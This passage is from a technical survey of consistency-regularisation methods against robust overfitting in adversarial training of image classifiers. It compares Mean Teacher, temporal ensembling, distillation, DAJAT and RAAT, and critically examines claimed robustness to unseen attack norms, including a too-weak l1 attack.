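| Distillation | The predictions of the network in training and of networks trained beforehand | Squared error |
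| Mean Teacher | The network's prediction for the attacked image and an averaged network's prediction for the clean one | Squared error |
| DAJAT | Predictions for clean copies with simple and complex augmentation | Jensen-Shannon |

In a test of four consistency methods on standard adversarial training, Mean Teacher had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. However, several of these methods also average the network's weights, which raises robust accuracy by itself.

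### Clean and attacked images in one network

TRADES already penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested similar penalties in standard AT by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a KL penalty, a squared-error penalty or no penalty. The robust generalisation gap stayed close to zero in all three runs for the first 100 epochs. It grew after the learning rate fell, but much less with either penalty than without one. Squared error gave the smallest gap and the highest robust test accuracy, but also the lowest clean accuracy.

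Tack and colleagues had found that comparing a clean view with an attacked one made standard AT about 2 points less robust. They trained with AutoAugment, which had already removed most of the overfitting, while Zhang and colleagues used only the base augmentation. The penalty may help only when a lot of overfitting remains.

### Present and past predictions

Temporal ensembling comes from semi-supervised learning. Dong, Xu and colleagues adapted it in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* because they suspected that one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to the true class, are too confident for images near a decision boundary. Their program stores one prediction p_i for each training image and updates it every epoch:

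$$p_i\leftarrow\eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

The loss adds a squared-error penalty to the cross-entropy:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\Big\{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta)-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2\Big\}$$

Here p̂_i is the stored prediction, rescaled to sum to 1. The attack raises both terms. With η = 0.9, the influence of one epoch's prediction halves after about seven epochs. The weight w rises to 30 during training.

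Suppose there are two classes and the stored prediction for a hard image gives the true class a probability of 0.6. Cross-entropy alone would push the network's probability towards 1, but with w = 30 the combined loss is lowest at about 0.61. For an easy image with a stored probability of 0.98, the combined loss is lowest at about 0.99. The network can therefore become confident on easy images without becoming confident on hard ones.

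Dong and colleagues added consistency regularisation to standard AT for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last, which made the final network 1.88 points more robust than the early-stopped baseline. On SVHN, final accuracy rose from 38.24% to 50.61%.

They also tried label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. It raised the best checkpoint to 49.02%, but the last checkpoint reached only 44.39%. Most of the overfitting therefore remained, which suggests that the softening needs to differ between images.

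### Teachers trained beforehand

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match the predictions of a teacher network. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined distillation with weight averaging, using two pretrained teachers, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Across five datasets and several training methods, robust accuracy rose by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points.

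The averaging settings may matter a great deal. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the combination no longer consistently prevented overfitting when the averaging started at a different epoch or used a different decay rate. Carefully tuned distillation from an adversarially trained teacher mitigated the overfitting without averaging or a second teacher.

A related method changes the labels instead of adding a penalty. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) mixes each one-hot label with a teacher's softened prediction, always keeping the true class the most probable. For example, mixing 60% of the label (1, 0, 0) with 40% of the prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives (0.8, 0.12, 0.08). The prediction's share grows during training as the teacher becomes more reliable. Wang and colleagues list this method at 26.42% under AutoAttack on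 CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, against 26.30% for temporal ensembling.

### Mean Teacher: averaging the network to make its own teacher

Mean Teacher also comes from semi-supervised learning. It needs no pretrained network, because the teacher is a running average of the student's weights. Zhang and colleagues chose it because comparing clean and attacked predictions within one network had lowered clean accuracy. For standard AT, their objective for one image is

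$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\Big\{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta_s}(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_{\theta_s}(x+\delta)-f_{\theta_t}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big\}$$

The student has weights θ_s, and the teacher's weights θ_t follow the same update rule as ordinary weight averaging, with decay rate η. Training works as follows:

1. For the first 100 epochs, train the student with ordinary standard AT, because its predictions are not yet accurate enough to serve as targets.
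2. When the learning rate first falls, at epoch 100, add the consistency loss. PGD-10 now looks for a perturbation that raises both the cross-entropy and the student's disagreement with the teacher.
3. Update the student by gradient descent on the combined loss, then update the teacher by averaging.
4. Raise λ gradually to 30 along a Gaussian curve.
5. Keep the teacher as the final network.

That curve usually multiplies the full weight by exp(−5(1 − t)²), where t runs from 0 to 1 over the ramp. The weight would then start at about 0.2, reach 8.6 halfway and end at 30.

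Suppose there are three classes, and the teacher predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) for the clean image while the student predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the attacked one. The squared error is 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.155. At full weight it adds 4.65 to the loss, compared with 0.69 from the cross-entropy, so the teacher's prediction has much more influence than the label here. But unlike KL, squared error can't exceed 2.

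At η = 0.999, an update's influence on the teacher halves in under two epochs, so the teacher reflects more recent training than the predictions stored by temporal ensembling. The method also takes much less computation than attacking two views. It needs one extra prediction per image, since the teacher's output for the clean image stays fixed during the attack.

The table compares results with and without Mean Teacher. It reports AutoAttack accuracy and clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, and the robust generalisation gap under PGD-10 at the last checkpoint. All networks use only the base augmentation.

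| Dataset, network | Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 83.62 → 83.56 | 46.96 → 50.75 | 42.05 → 17.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.69 → 82.36 | 49.57 → 51.16 | 26.17 → 15.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Standard AT | 86.84 → 84.52 | 51.56 → 53.46 | 50.82 → 21.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 83.96 → 85.28 | 52.14 → 55.03 | 43.99 → 18.06 |
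| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 56.96 → 58.17 | 24.13 → 26.03 | 69.05 → 36.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 57.14 → 58.20 | 24.20 → 25.72 | 52.30 → 32.86 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 88.96 → 91.67 | 46.41 → 50.71 | 48.59 → 26.53 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 90.56 → 90.48 | 43.20 → 50.68 | 30.02 → 23.37 |

Robustness improves in all eight rows, by 1.5 to 7.5 points, and the gap narrows in each. The largest gain, for TRADES on SVHN, calls for some caution because accuracy under PGD-100 barely changed, from 60.63% to 60.69%, and accuracy under a margin-based attack fell from 56.61% to 54.90%. The unusually large difference between the baseline's accuracy under PGD-100 and under AutoAttack suggests that the TRADES baseline had a weakness that PGD did not expose, and that Mean Teacher removed part of it.

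### The late start and the ramp

Starting the consistency loss at epoch 1 instead of epoch 100 narrowed the gap further but made the standard AT network less accurate on both clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues also tried starting at epoch 100 without a ramp.

| Start and ramp | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1, with ramp | 79.46 | 49.63 | 13.23 |
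| Epoch 100, with ramp | 83.56 | 50.75 | 17.41 |
| Epoch 100, without ramp | 81.75 | 50.55 | 16.24 |

The ramp's main benefit is 1.81 points of clean accuracy, since it changes robustness by only 0.20.

### The methods in a common test

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of four consistency methods added to standard adversarial training. The table includes their re-run of the loss between two attacked views.

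| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 83.62 | 50.79 | 46.96 | 42.05 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 83.63 | 52.97 | 49.22 | 20.77 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.56 | 55.38 | 50.30 | 18.76 |
| Two attacked views | 84.73 | 54.90 | 49.16 | 17.64 |
| Mean Teacher | 83.56 | 55.71 | 50.75 | 17.41 |

Mean Teacher scores 0.45 points higher than temporal ensembling under AutoAttack, but this difference is too small to rely on without results from repeated runs. Its advantage is clearer with TRADES, where it reached 51.16% and temporal ensembling reached 48.97%. Temporal ensembling's result is lower than that of plain TRADES, as is the result for two attacked views.

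The ranking of distillation is less certain. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, distillation with weight averaging scored 50.42% at the best checkpoint and 49.83% at the last, almost the same as temporal ensembling's 50.59% and 49.62%. Its clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was higher, at 84.84% against 82.35%. The two laboratories' distillation results at the best checkpoint differ by about 1.2 points, which is more than most of the differences between methods.

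### Consistency or weight averaging?

Mean Teacher adds a consistency loss and evaluates the model with averaged weights. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues compared the teacher with the student, whose weights are not averaged. The teacher was more robust soon after the learning rate fell, but the student had almost caught up by the end of training. Their robust generalisation gaps were nearly identical, and both were far smaller than that of standard AT. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the smaller gap mainly to the consistency loss, and a slight improvement in robust accuracy to weight averaging.

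The padding-and-cropping runs of Rebuffi and colleagues provide independent support, since averaging alone did not prevent robust overfitting there.

Averaging may still help through the teacher's predictions. The student in the ablation appears to have trained with the averaged teacher, so testing the student without averaging would not remove the averaged teacher's influence. In a separate test, raising η from 0.90 to 0.999 narrowed the gap and improved robustness. Training a network to match an unaveraged copy of itself, with the same late start and ramp, would be a cleaner comparison.

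The gain at the best checkpoint is also harder to credit to consistency. For a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues list AutoAttack accuracies of 49.89% for standard AT with weight averaging alone, 49.82% for distillation with averaging, and 50.12% for temporal ensembling. Mean Teacher's 50.75% is less than a point above averaging alone, although the two figures come from different laboratories and slightly different networks. Consistency with a teacher may therefore add much less than its 3.79-point gain over standard AT for someone who already uses early stopping and weight averaging.

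### Joint training on simple and complex augmentations

DAJAT, the joint training method of Addepalli and colleagues, starts from a different problem. They call an augmentation simple if it preserves low-level features such as colour, as crops and flips do, and complex if it changes them, as AutoAugment does. Complex augmentation makes the training images more varied but less like the test images. They describe this conflict with a bound from the theory of learning across different kinds of data:

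$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}\le\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{aug}}+\tfrac12\,d(\mathrm{aug},\mathrm{test})+c$$

The first term on the right is the error on augmented images, d measures how much those images differ from test images, and c is the lowest combined error that one network of the chosen kind can achieve on both. More variety can reduce overfitting to the augmented images, but a larger d can cancel the benefit. A larger network can lower c by fitting both kinds of image.

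Addepalli and colleagues argue that d is especially large for attacked images. An attack changes pixel values, so altering an image's colours changes the attack's starting point and the perturbations it produces. The team measured the shift with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images.

| Augmentation compared with none | Distance, clean images | Distance, attacked images | Increase |
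|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 24.02 | 33.41 | 9.39 |
| AutoAugment | 37.62 | 43.75 | 6.13 |

Attacked AutoAugment images are the furthest from their unaugmented counterparts, but the attack increases the distance more for the base augmentation. The measurements therefore support the claim that AutoAugment causes a large shift, but not the claim that attacks amplify this shift more than the one caused by the base augmentation.

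The shift reduces robustness on ordinary test images, which are the ones that matter in the evaluation. With TRADES, adversarial weight perturbation and two-step attacks, a ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment alone was 1.89 points less robust on these images than one trained with the base augmentation, but 6.15 points more robust on test images that also had AutoAugment applied.

DAJAT trains on both kinds of copy but gives each its own batch normalisation layers. At test time, it uses the layers for the base augmentation. Batch normalisation layers hold only 0.05% of the network's parameters, so both kinds of copy still train nearly all of them. On a WRN-34-10, separate layers gave 57.22% robust accuracy under the GAMA attack, compared with 53.86% for shared layers. Using the AutoAugment layers at test time instead lowered robust accuracy to 44.45%.

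The method's gradually increasing budget also keeps its two-step attacks from failing. In a test on the WRN-34-10 without the extra copies, robust accuracy fell from 54.76% at the best checkpoint to 44.87% at the last with a fixed budget, but ended at 55.58% with an increasing one.

The next table compares DAJAT with TRADES plus adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging. DAJAT used one base copy and two AutoAugment copies, and both methods ran for 110 epochs. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

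| Dataset, network | Clean, baseline (%) | Clean, DAJAT (%) | AutoAttack, baseline (%) | AutoAttack, DAJAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 85.99 | 49.67 | 51.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.10 | 88.90 | 55.87 | 56.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88 | 66.84 | 25.52 | 27.32 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.73 | 68.74 | 29.59 | 31.30 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 82.03 | 86.01 | 56.89 | 62.31 |

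The baseline for these gains already includes two remedies for robust overfitting. On the small CIFAR-10 network, an epoch takes slightly less time with DAJAT than with the baseline. Training length explains some of the difference, though. The baseline on that network reached 51.45% after 200 epochs, almost equal to DAJAT's result after 110. When DAJAT also trained for 200 epochs, with more attack steps in later stages, it reached 52.50%.

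It is less clear that the extra copies need complex augmentation to improve robustness. In the 110-epoch comparison described earlier, replacing the second base copy with an AutoAugment copy raised accuracy under GAMA by 1.39 points. In another table in the same paper, the results are nearly the same, at 51.30% with two base copies and 51.23% with one of each. AutoAugment improves clean accuracy more consistently, by 1.67 points in the first comparison and 1.25 in the second.

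### Training without labels

Adversarial contrastive learning applies consistency without labels. The network learns to give similar internal representations to different views of one image, including attacked views, and to separate them from those of other images. The choice of augmentation matters even more because the views provide the training signal that labels would otherwise supply.

DYNACL, a method for this setting, starts with strong augmentation and gradually weakens it, so later training images look more like ordinary ones. Tack and colleagues did the reverse with TRADES, adding AutoAugment only halfway through training. The two schedules serve different purposes because TRADES has labels from the start and needs the extra variety mainly when overfitting begins.

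### Consistency between blended images

The newest method with detailed AutoAttack results is Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), which Wang and colleagues published in 2026. Like the loss of Tack and colleagues, it attacks two augmented views of each image. It then blends the attacked views and compares the prediction for the blend with a blend of the predictions for the clean views:

$$\ell\Big(f_\theta\big(\mu x_1'+(1-\mu)x_2'\big),\ \mu f_\theta(x_1)+(1-\mu)f_\theta(x_2)\Big)$$

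Here x₁ and x₂ are the augmented views, x₁′ and x₂′ are their attacked versions, and μ sets the proportions of the blend. If the clean predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the target for an equal blend is (0.8, 0.2). The network can therefore respond differently to the two views, as long as its response changes steadily between them.

RAAT also uses weaker perturbations for images close to a decision boundary. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues identified images that an attack could push across the boundary with less than a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the perturbations on these images hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, whereas doing so on other images made the network much less robust.

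Over three runs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT reached 47.94 ± 0.25% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.72 ± 0.22% for the loss between two attacked views. That difference is within the variation between runs. On the WRN-28-10, RAAT was 0.93 points more robust than that loss, but plain TRADES was just as robust as RAAT, at 51.88% against 51.76%. RAAT's clean accuracy was 2.19 points higher than that of TRADES.

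A stronger version adds RAAT to the code of ReBAT, a 2023 method that already uses weight averaging. The table compares its results with others that Wang and colleagues list for a PreAct-ResNet-18, including those of RPAT, a 2025 method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging alone | 83.50 | 49.89 | 57.26 | 25.83 |
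| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 | 56.13 | 27.60 |
| RPAT | 82.27 | 50.75 | 56.43 | 27.63 |
| RAAT on ReBAT's code | 82.76 | 51.65 | 56.92 | 28.08 |

RAAT improves on ReBAT's robust accuracy by 0.93 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, with slightly higher clean accuracy on both. These figures are reported without the spread over repeated runs, and some of the competing results come from other papers. RAAT's CIFAR-10 result is also below the 52.50% that DAJAT reached on a ResNet-18 in 2022, and DAJAT also had higher clean accuracy on the shorter schedule.

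## Do the gains carry over to other attack types and larger perturbation budgets?

An attacker can use a different norm or budget from the one a network was trained against. In tests by Tack and colleagues, networks trained with the consistency loss and AutoAugment withstand nearly every unseen attack better than fully trained baselines. Much of that advantage probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, and the largest gains, against ℓ1 attacks, were measured with an attack that was too weak. A separate benchmark suggests that augmentation does improve robustness to unseen attacks, by up to about 3 points more than robustness to the training attack would predict.

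### How the norm balls overlap

A norm ball is the set of all perturbations within a given budget. For an image stored as d numbers, the three norms of a perturbation δ satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2$$

On CIFAR-10, a network that withstood every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 would also withstand every ℓ2 or ℓ1 change up to 8/255. This guarantee does not extend to larger ℓ2 or ℓ1 budgets, and the unseen attacks in these tests have budgets of up to 300/255 in ℓ2 and 4000/255 in ℓ1.

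Such an attack stays inside the ℓ∞ ball used in training if it spreads its changes evenly enough. The table applies to an attacker that uses the whole budget.

| Test budget | Shift per number if spread over all 3,072 | Fewest numbers it must change to keep every shift within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 150/255 | 2.7/255 | 352 |
| ℓ2, 300/255 | 5.4/255 | 1,407 |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 | 0.65/255 | 250 |
| ℓ1, 4000/255 | 1.3/255 | 500 |

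A perturbation in a random direction with an ℓ2 length of 150/255 shifts about 10 of the 3,072 numbers by more than 8/255. At 300/255, it shifts about 430 that far. Real attacks are usually less even, because they put more of the budget where the gradient is large. ℓ∞ training therefore covers, or nearly covers, many of the ℓ2 perturbations, but it gives little protection against an ℓ1 attack that concentrates its whole budget on 16 numbers.

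Within the same norm, a larger perturbation budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. An ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 is therefore a weaker version of the training attack and adds no new perturbations, while an attack of 16/255 also allows perturbations too large for the training attack.

The same ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets are also weaker, relative to the ℓ∞ training budget, on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because Tiny-ImageNet images are larger. Each image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 300/255 spread evenly shifts each value by only 2.7/255.

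### Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks

Tack and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet-18 networks at ℓ∞ 8/255 and attacked them with PGD-100 under six other budgets. As in their main results, the baselines use only the base augmentation, and the networks with the consistency loss also use AutoAugment. Each cell gives robust accuracy (%) without and with the loss.

| Dataset, method | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | ℓ2 150/255 | ℓ2 300/255 | ℓ1 2000/255 | ℓ1 4000/255 |
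|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard AT | 65.93 → 73.74 | 19.23 → 23.47 | 52.56 → 65.81 | 25.68 → 36.87 | 45.96 → 58.66 | 36.85 → 50.79 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 68.30 → 70.33 | 24.17 → 26.52 | 56.14 → 63.70 | 28.94 → 39.16 | 44.08 → 56.48 | 29.58 → 48.32 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 67.76 → 72.67 | 23.36 → 30.31 | 57.17 → 66.17 | 30.98 → 43.76 | 46.61 → 60.57 | 34.63 → 54.19 |
| CIFAR-100, standard AT | 36.14 → 46.11 | 7.37 → 11.53 | 27.97 → 39.77 | 11.98 → 20.69 | 30.48 → 36.04 | 27.29 → 32.75 |
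| Tiny-ImageNet, standard AT | 23.23 → 34.18 | 2.69 → 5.74 | 28.05 → 40.06 | 17.80 → 30.62 | 33.30 → 43.90 | 31.55 → 42.65 |

Robust accuracy rises in all 30 comparisons. The average gain is smallest at twice the training budget, where gains range from 2.35 to 6.95 points and the best network still misclassifies about 70% of the attacked images. Against ℓ2 attacks, gains range from 7.56 to 13.25 points. The largest gains are 18.74 points for TRADES and 19.56 points for MART, both against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 4000/255.

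For standard AT on CIFAR-10, the gains under ℓ2 attack are about as large as those under the training attack. The consistency loss and AutoAugment together add 11.52 points under PGD-100 at the training budget and 11.19 at ℓ2 300/255. TRADES gains only about 4 points under the training attack but 10.22 at ℓ2 300/255.

All these results come from PGD, which exaggerated the gains on the training attack. The gains on unseen attacks could also shrink under AutoAttack.

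### How much comes from avoiding overfitting?

The baselines in these tests are fully trained networks, which had lost much of their robustness to overfitting. On the training attack, early stopping alone provides about two-thirds of standard AT's gain under PGD-100. The results on unseen attacks include neither an early-stopped baseline nor a network trained with AutoAugment alone, so they do not isolate the loss's own contribution.

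The closest substitute is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which reduces robust overfitting in a different way and apparently used only the base augmentation here. Tack and colleagues tested it on the same ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The table shows robust accuracies (%), and the last column is AWP's gain over standard adversarial training (AT) divided by the consistency loss's gain.

| Dataset | Attack | Standard AT | AWP | Consistency loss | AWP's gain as a share |
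|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 150/255 | 52.56 | 61.39 | 65.81 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 300/255 | 25.68 | 36.05 | 36.87 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 2000/255 | 45.96 | 56.30 | 58.66 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 4000/255 | 36.85 | 48.37 | 50.79 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 150/255 | 27.65 | 35.71 | 39.77 | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 300/255 | 11.08 | 20.18 | 20.69 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ1 2000/255 | 26.49 | 33.63 | 36.04 | 75% |
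| CIFAR-100 | ℓ1 4000/255 | 21.48 | 30.38 | 32.75 | 79% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2 150/255 | 28.05 | 33.31 | 40.06 | 44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2 300/255 | 17.80 | 26.86 | 30.62 | 71% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ1 2000/255 | 33.30 | 35.48 | 43.90 | 21% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ1 4000/255 | 31.55 | 34.22 | 42.65 | 24% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, AWP obtains between two-thirds and nearly all of the gain, so a large improvement on unseen attacks is possible without two attacked views or strong augmentation. The improvement seems to come mostly from preventing overfitting.

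Tiny-ImageNet is an apparent exception, where AWP obtains less than a quarter of the consistency loss's ℓ1 gain because its clean accuracy is lower (40.25% against 50.15%). At ℓ1 4000/255, both networks keep 85% of their clean accuracy, while standard AT keeps 76%.

By the same calculation, AWP keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy than the consistency loss does in 11 of the table's 12 rows, and the two tie in the other. The comparison is a little unfair to the consistency loss, because the extra images its network gets right are probably difficult ones that an attack can easily flip. Its higher absolute accuracy is still a reason to choose that network, but it's weak evidence that matching attacked predictions teaches a network something about unfamiliar attacks.

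### Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks

Tack and colleagues also tested networks trained with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 128/255. For these, they combined the consistency loss with colour changes and Cutout instead of the full AutoAugment. The cells again show PGD-100 accuracy (%) without and with the loss.

| Dataset, method | ℓ2 64/255 | ℓ2 256/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | ℓ1 2000/255 | ℓ1 4000/255 |
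|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard AT | 79.06 → 82.80 | 41.98 → 41.25 | 57.67 → 64.76 | 2.96 → 3.59 | 80.60 → 82.08 | 79.05 → 80.92 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 78.02 → 81.38 | 41.69 → 51.22 | 61.49 → 67.83 | 10.69 → 12.57 | 78.18 → 81.36 | 77.04 → 80.49 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.27 → 80.91 | 42.30 → 49.53 | 59.22 → 67.61 | 5.11 → 6.38 | 77.64 → 80.71 | 76.44 → 79.45 |
| CIFAR-100, standard AT | 51.34 → 53.83 | 16.65 → 19.64 | 31.00 → 34.54 | 1.61 → 1.83 | 54.32 → 54.33 | 52.82 → 53.00 |
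| Tiny-ImageNet, standard AT | 44.95 → 45.63 | 18.65 → 19.63 | 14.27 → 14.93 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 51.35 → 51.69 | 51.04 → 51.06 |

Accuracy rises in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception is standard AT on CIFAR-10 at twice the training budget, where it falls from 41.98% to 41.25%. The paper says the loss consistently and significantly improves robustness to unseen attacks. This overlooks the fall and overstates the results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where several gains are below 0.4 points.

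On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss raises robust accuracy by 6 to 8 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 222/255. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the ℓ2 norm can reach 887/255, almost seven times the training budget, and every network misclassifies most images. The best, TRADES with the consistency loss, has a robust accuracy of 12.57%. The loss therefore does not replace training at a suitable budget.

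### The ℓ1 attack was too weak

The results for ℓ2-trained networks contain an impossible pair of figures. By the inequality between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, any ℓ2 perturbation of at most 64/255 on a CIFAR image satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{64}{255}\approx\frac{3547}{255}$$

A perturbation within the ℓ2 budget of 64/255 has an ℓ1 norm of at most about 3547/255 on a 32×32 colour image. This is below the ℓ1 budget of 4000/255, so the ℓ1 attack could use every perturbation available to the ℓ2 attack. True robust accuracy therefore can't be higher at ℓ1 4000/255 than at ℓ2 64/255. But on CIFAR-100, the standard AT baseline scores 52.82% under the ℓ1 attack and 51.34% under the ℓ2 attack. The test set has 10,000 images, so the ℓ1 attack missed at least 148 that the ℓ2 attack showed to be vulnerable.

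The other CIFAR rows satisfy the inequality, but the attacks used there could still be weak. On CIFAR-10, the standard AT baseline scores 79.06% and 79.05% under the same two attacks, although the ℓ1 attack allows a much larger set of perturbations. Doubling the ℓ1 budget from 2000/255 to 4000/255 lowered accuracy by only 1.55 points.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives two reasons why earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD were weak. First, the steepest step within an ℓ1 ball changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, so progress is slow. Second, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and earlier attacks enforced this by projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping, which can leave part of the perturbation budget unused.

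Suppose an image has two pixel values, (0.9, 0.5), and the ℓ1 budget is 0.3. A gradient step proposes the change (0.5, 0.3).

1. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball shortens the change to (0.25, 0.05).
2. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.05), which uses half of the budget.
3. The correct projection applies both limits together and gives (0.1, 0.2), which uses all of it.

Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, uses the correct projection. It changes a fifth of the image's pixel values at each step at first, and fewer as it proceeds. It searches within three times the permitted budget, then twice the budget, and finally the budget itself. Croce and Hein combine two versions of this attack with FAB and an ℓ1 version of Square Attack to make an ℓ1 AutoAttack.

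They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ℓ1 budgets of 8 and 12. The consistency experiments used budgets of 2000/255 and 4000/255, or about 7.8 and 15.7. The next table shows both sets of results. The PGD-100 rows are for standard AT on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attack | Budgets | Smaller budget (%) | Larger budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2-trained baseline | PGD-100 | 7.8 and 15.7 | 80.60 | 79.05 |
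| ℓ2-trained, Rice and colleagues | ℓ1 AutoAttack | 8 and 12 | 42.9 | 24.0 |
| ℓ∞-trained baseline | PGD-100 | 7.8 and 15.7 | 45.96 | 36.85 |
| ℓ∞-trained with consistency loss | PGD-100 | 7.8 and 15.7 | 58.66 | 50.79 |
| ℓ∞-trained, Engstrom and colleagues | ℓ1 AutoAttack | 8 and 12 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| ℓ1-trained at budget 12 | ℓ1 AutoAttack | 8 and 12 | 70.6 | 60.3 |

The comparison between the two ℓ2-trained networks is the most informative, because both are PreAct-ResNet-18s trained at almost the same budget. Their accuracies at the smaller ℓ1 budget differ by nearly 38 points, which differences in training can hardly explain. The projection error alone cannot explain the gap either, since SLIDE, an earlier PGD attack, reduced the accuracy of Rice and colleagues' network to 49.9% at budget 8. The PGD-100 attack in the consistency experiments must also have been much weaker than SLIDE.

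The five ℓ∞-trained networks that Croce and Hein tested had accuracies between 16.0% and 30.1% at budget 8 and between 4.9% and 16.9% at budget 12. Three networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together had accuracies between 46.5% and 51.9% at budget 12. The 50.79% for the network trained with the consistency loss is hard to believe, because it would match these three at a larger budget even though it was not trained on ℓ1 attacks.

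The ℓ1 measurements were also unstable. The AWP comparison and the main table of unseen attacks use different runs of standard AT on CIFAR-100. At ℓ1 4000/255, the two runs score 21.48% and 27.29%. This difference of 5.81 points is larger than the 5.46-point gain from the consistency loss in the main table.

A weak attack can still rank networks in the right order, so some of the ℓ1 gain may be real, but its size is unknown until someone repeats the test with a stronger attack. The claim by Tack and colleagues that their method is especially effective against ℓ1 attacks is therefore unsupported. The ℓ2 results do not have this problem, though they would also benefit from a test with AutoAttack.

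### What robustness to the training attack predicts

A method that improves robustness to the training attack will usually improve robustness to similar attacks too. It generalises unusually well only if networks trained with it do better on unseen attacks than other networks with the same robustness to the training attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures this across 706 networks, 396 of them trained on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

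For those 396 networks, the benchmark uses six unseen attacks:

- an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 12/255
- an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5
- PPGD and LPA, two attacks limited by a perceptual distance, which compares images through the internal features of a neural network
- StAdv, which distorts the positions of pixels
- ReColor, which changes an image's colours

The benchmark's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks use MM5, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack. On public models, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average, so the benchmark's figures are more reliable than PGD results. The benchmark has no ℓ1 attack, so the doubts about that norm remain.

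On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the six unseen attacks was 18 points lower than accuracy under the training attack for ℓ∞-trained networks, and 42 points lower for ℓ2-trained ones. Li and colleagues used linear fits to predict a network's accuracy under each unseen attack from its accuracy under the training attack. The fits explained more than 70% of the variation for attacks with a larger budget or another ℓp norm, and predictions were better for a larger budget than for another norm. For LPA and StAdv, they explained almost none of the variation among ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, so a gain at ℓ∞ 8/255 is no reason to expect better resistance to those two attacks.

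The fit depends partly on which networks are in the collection. When Li and colleagues left out the weaker ones, the prediction for the ℓ2 attack became less accurate, perhaps because the stronger networks came from more varied training methods.

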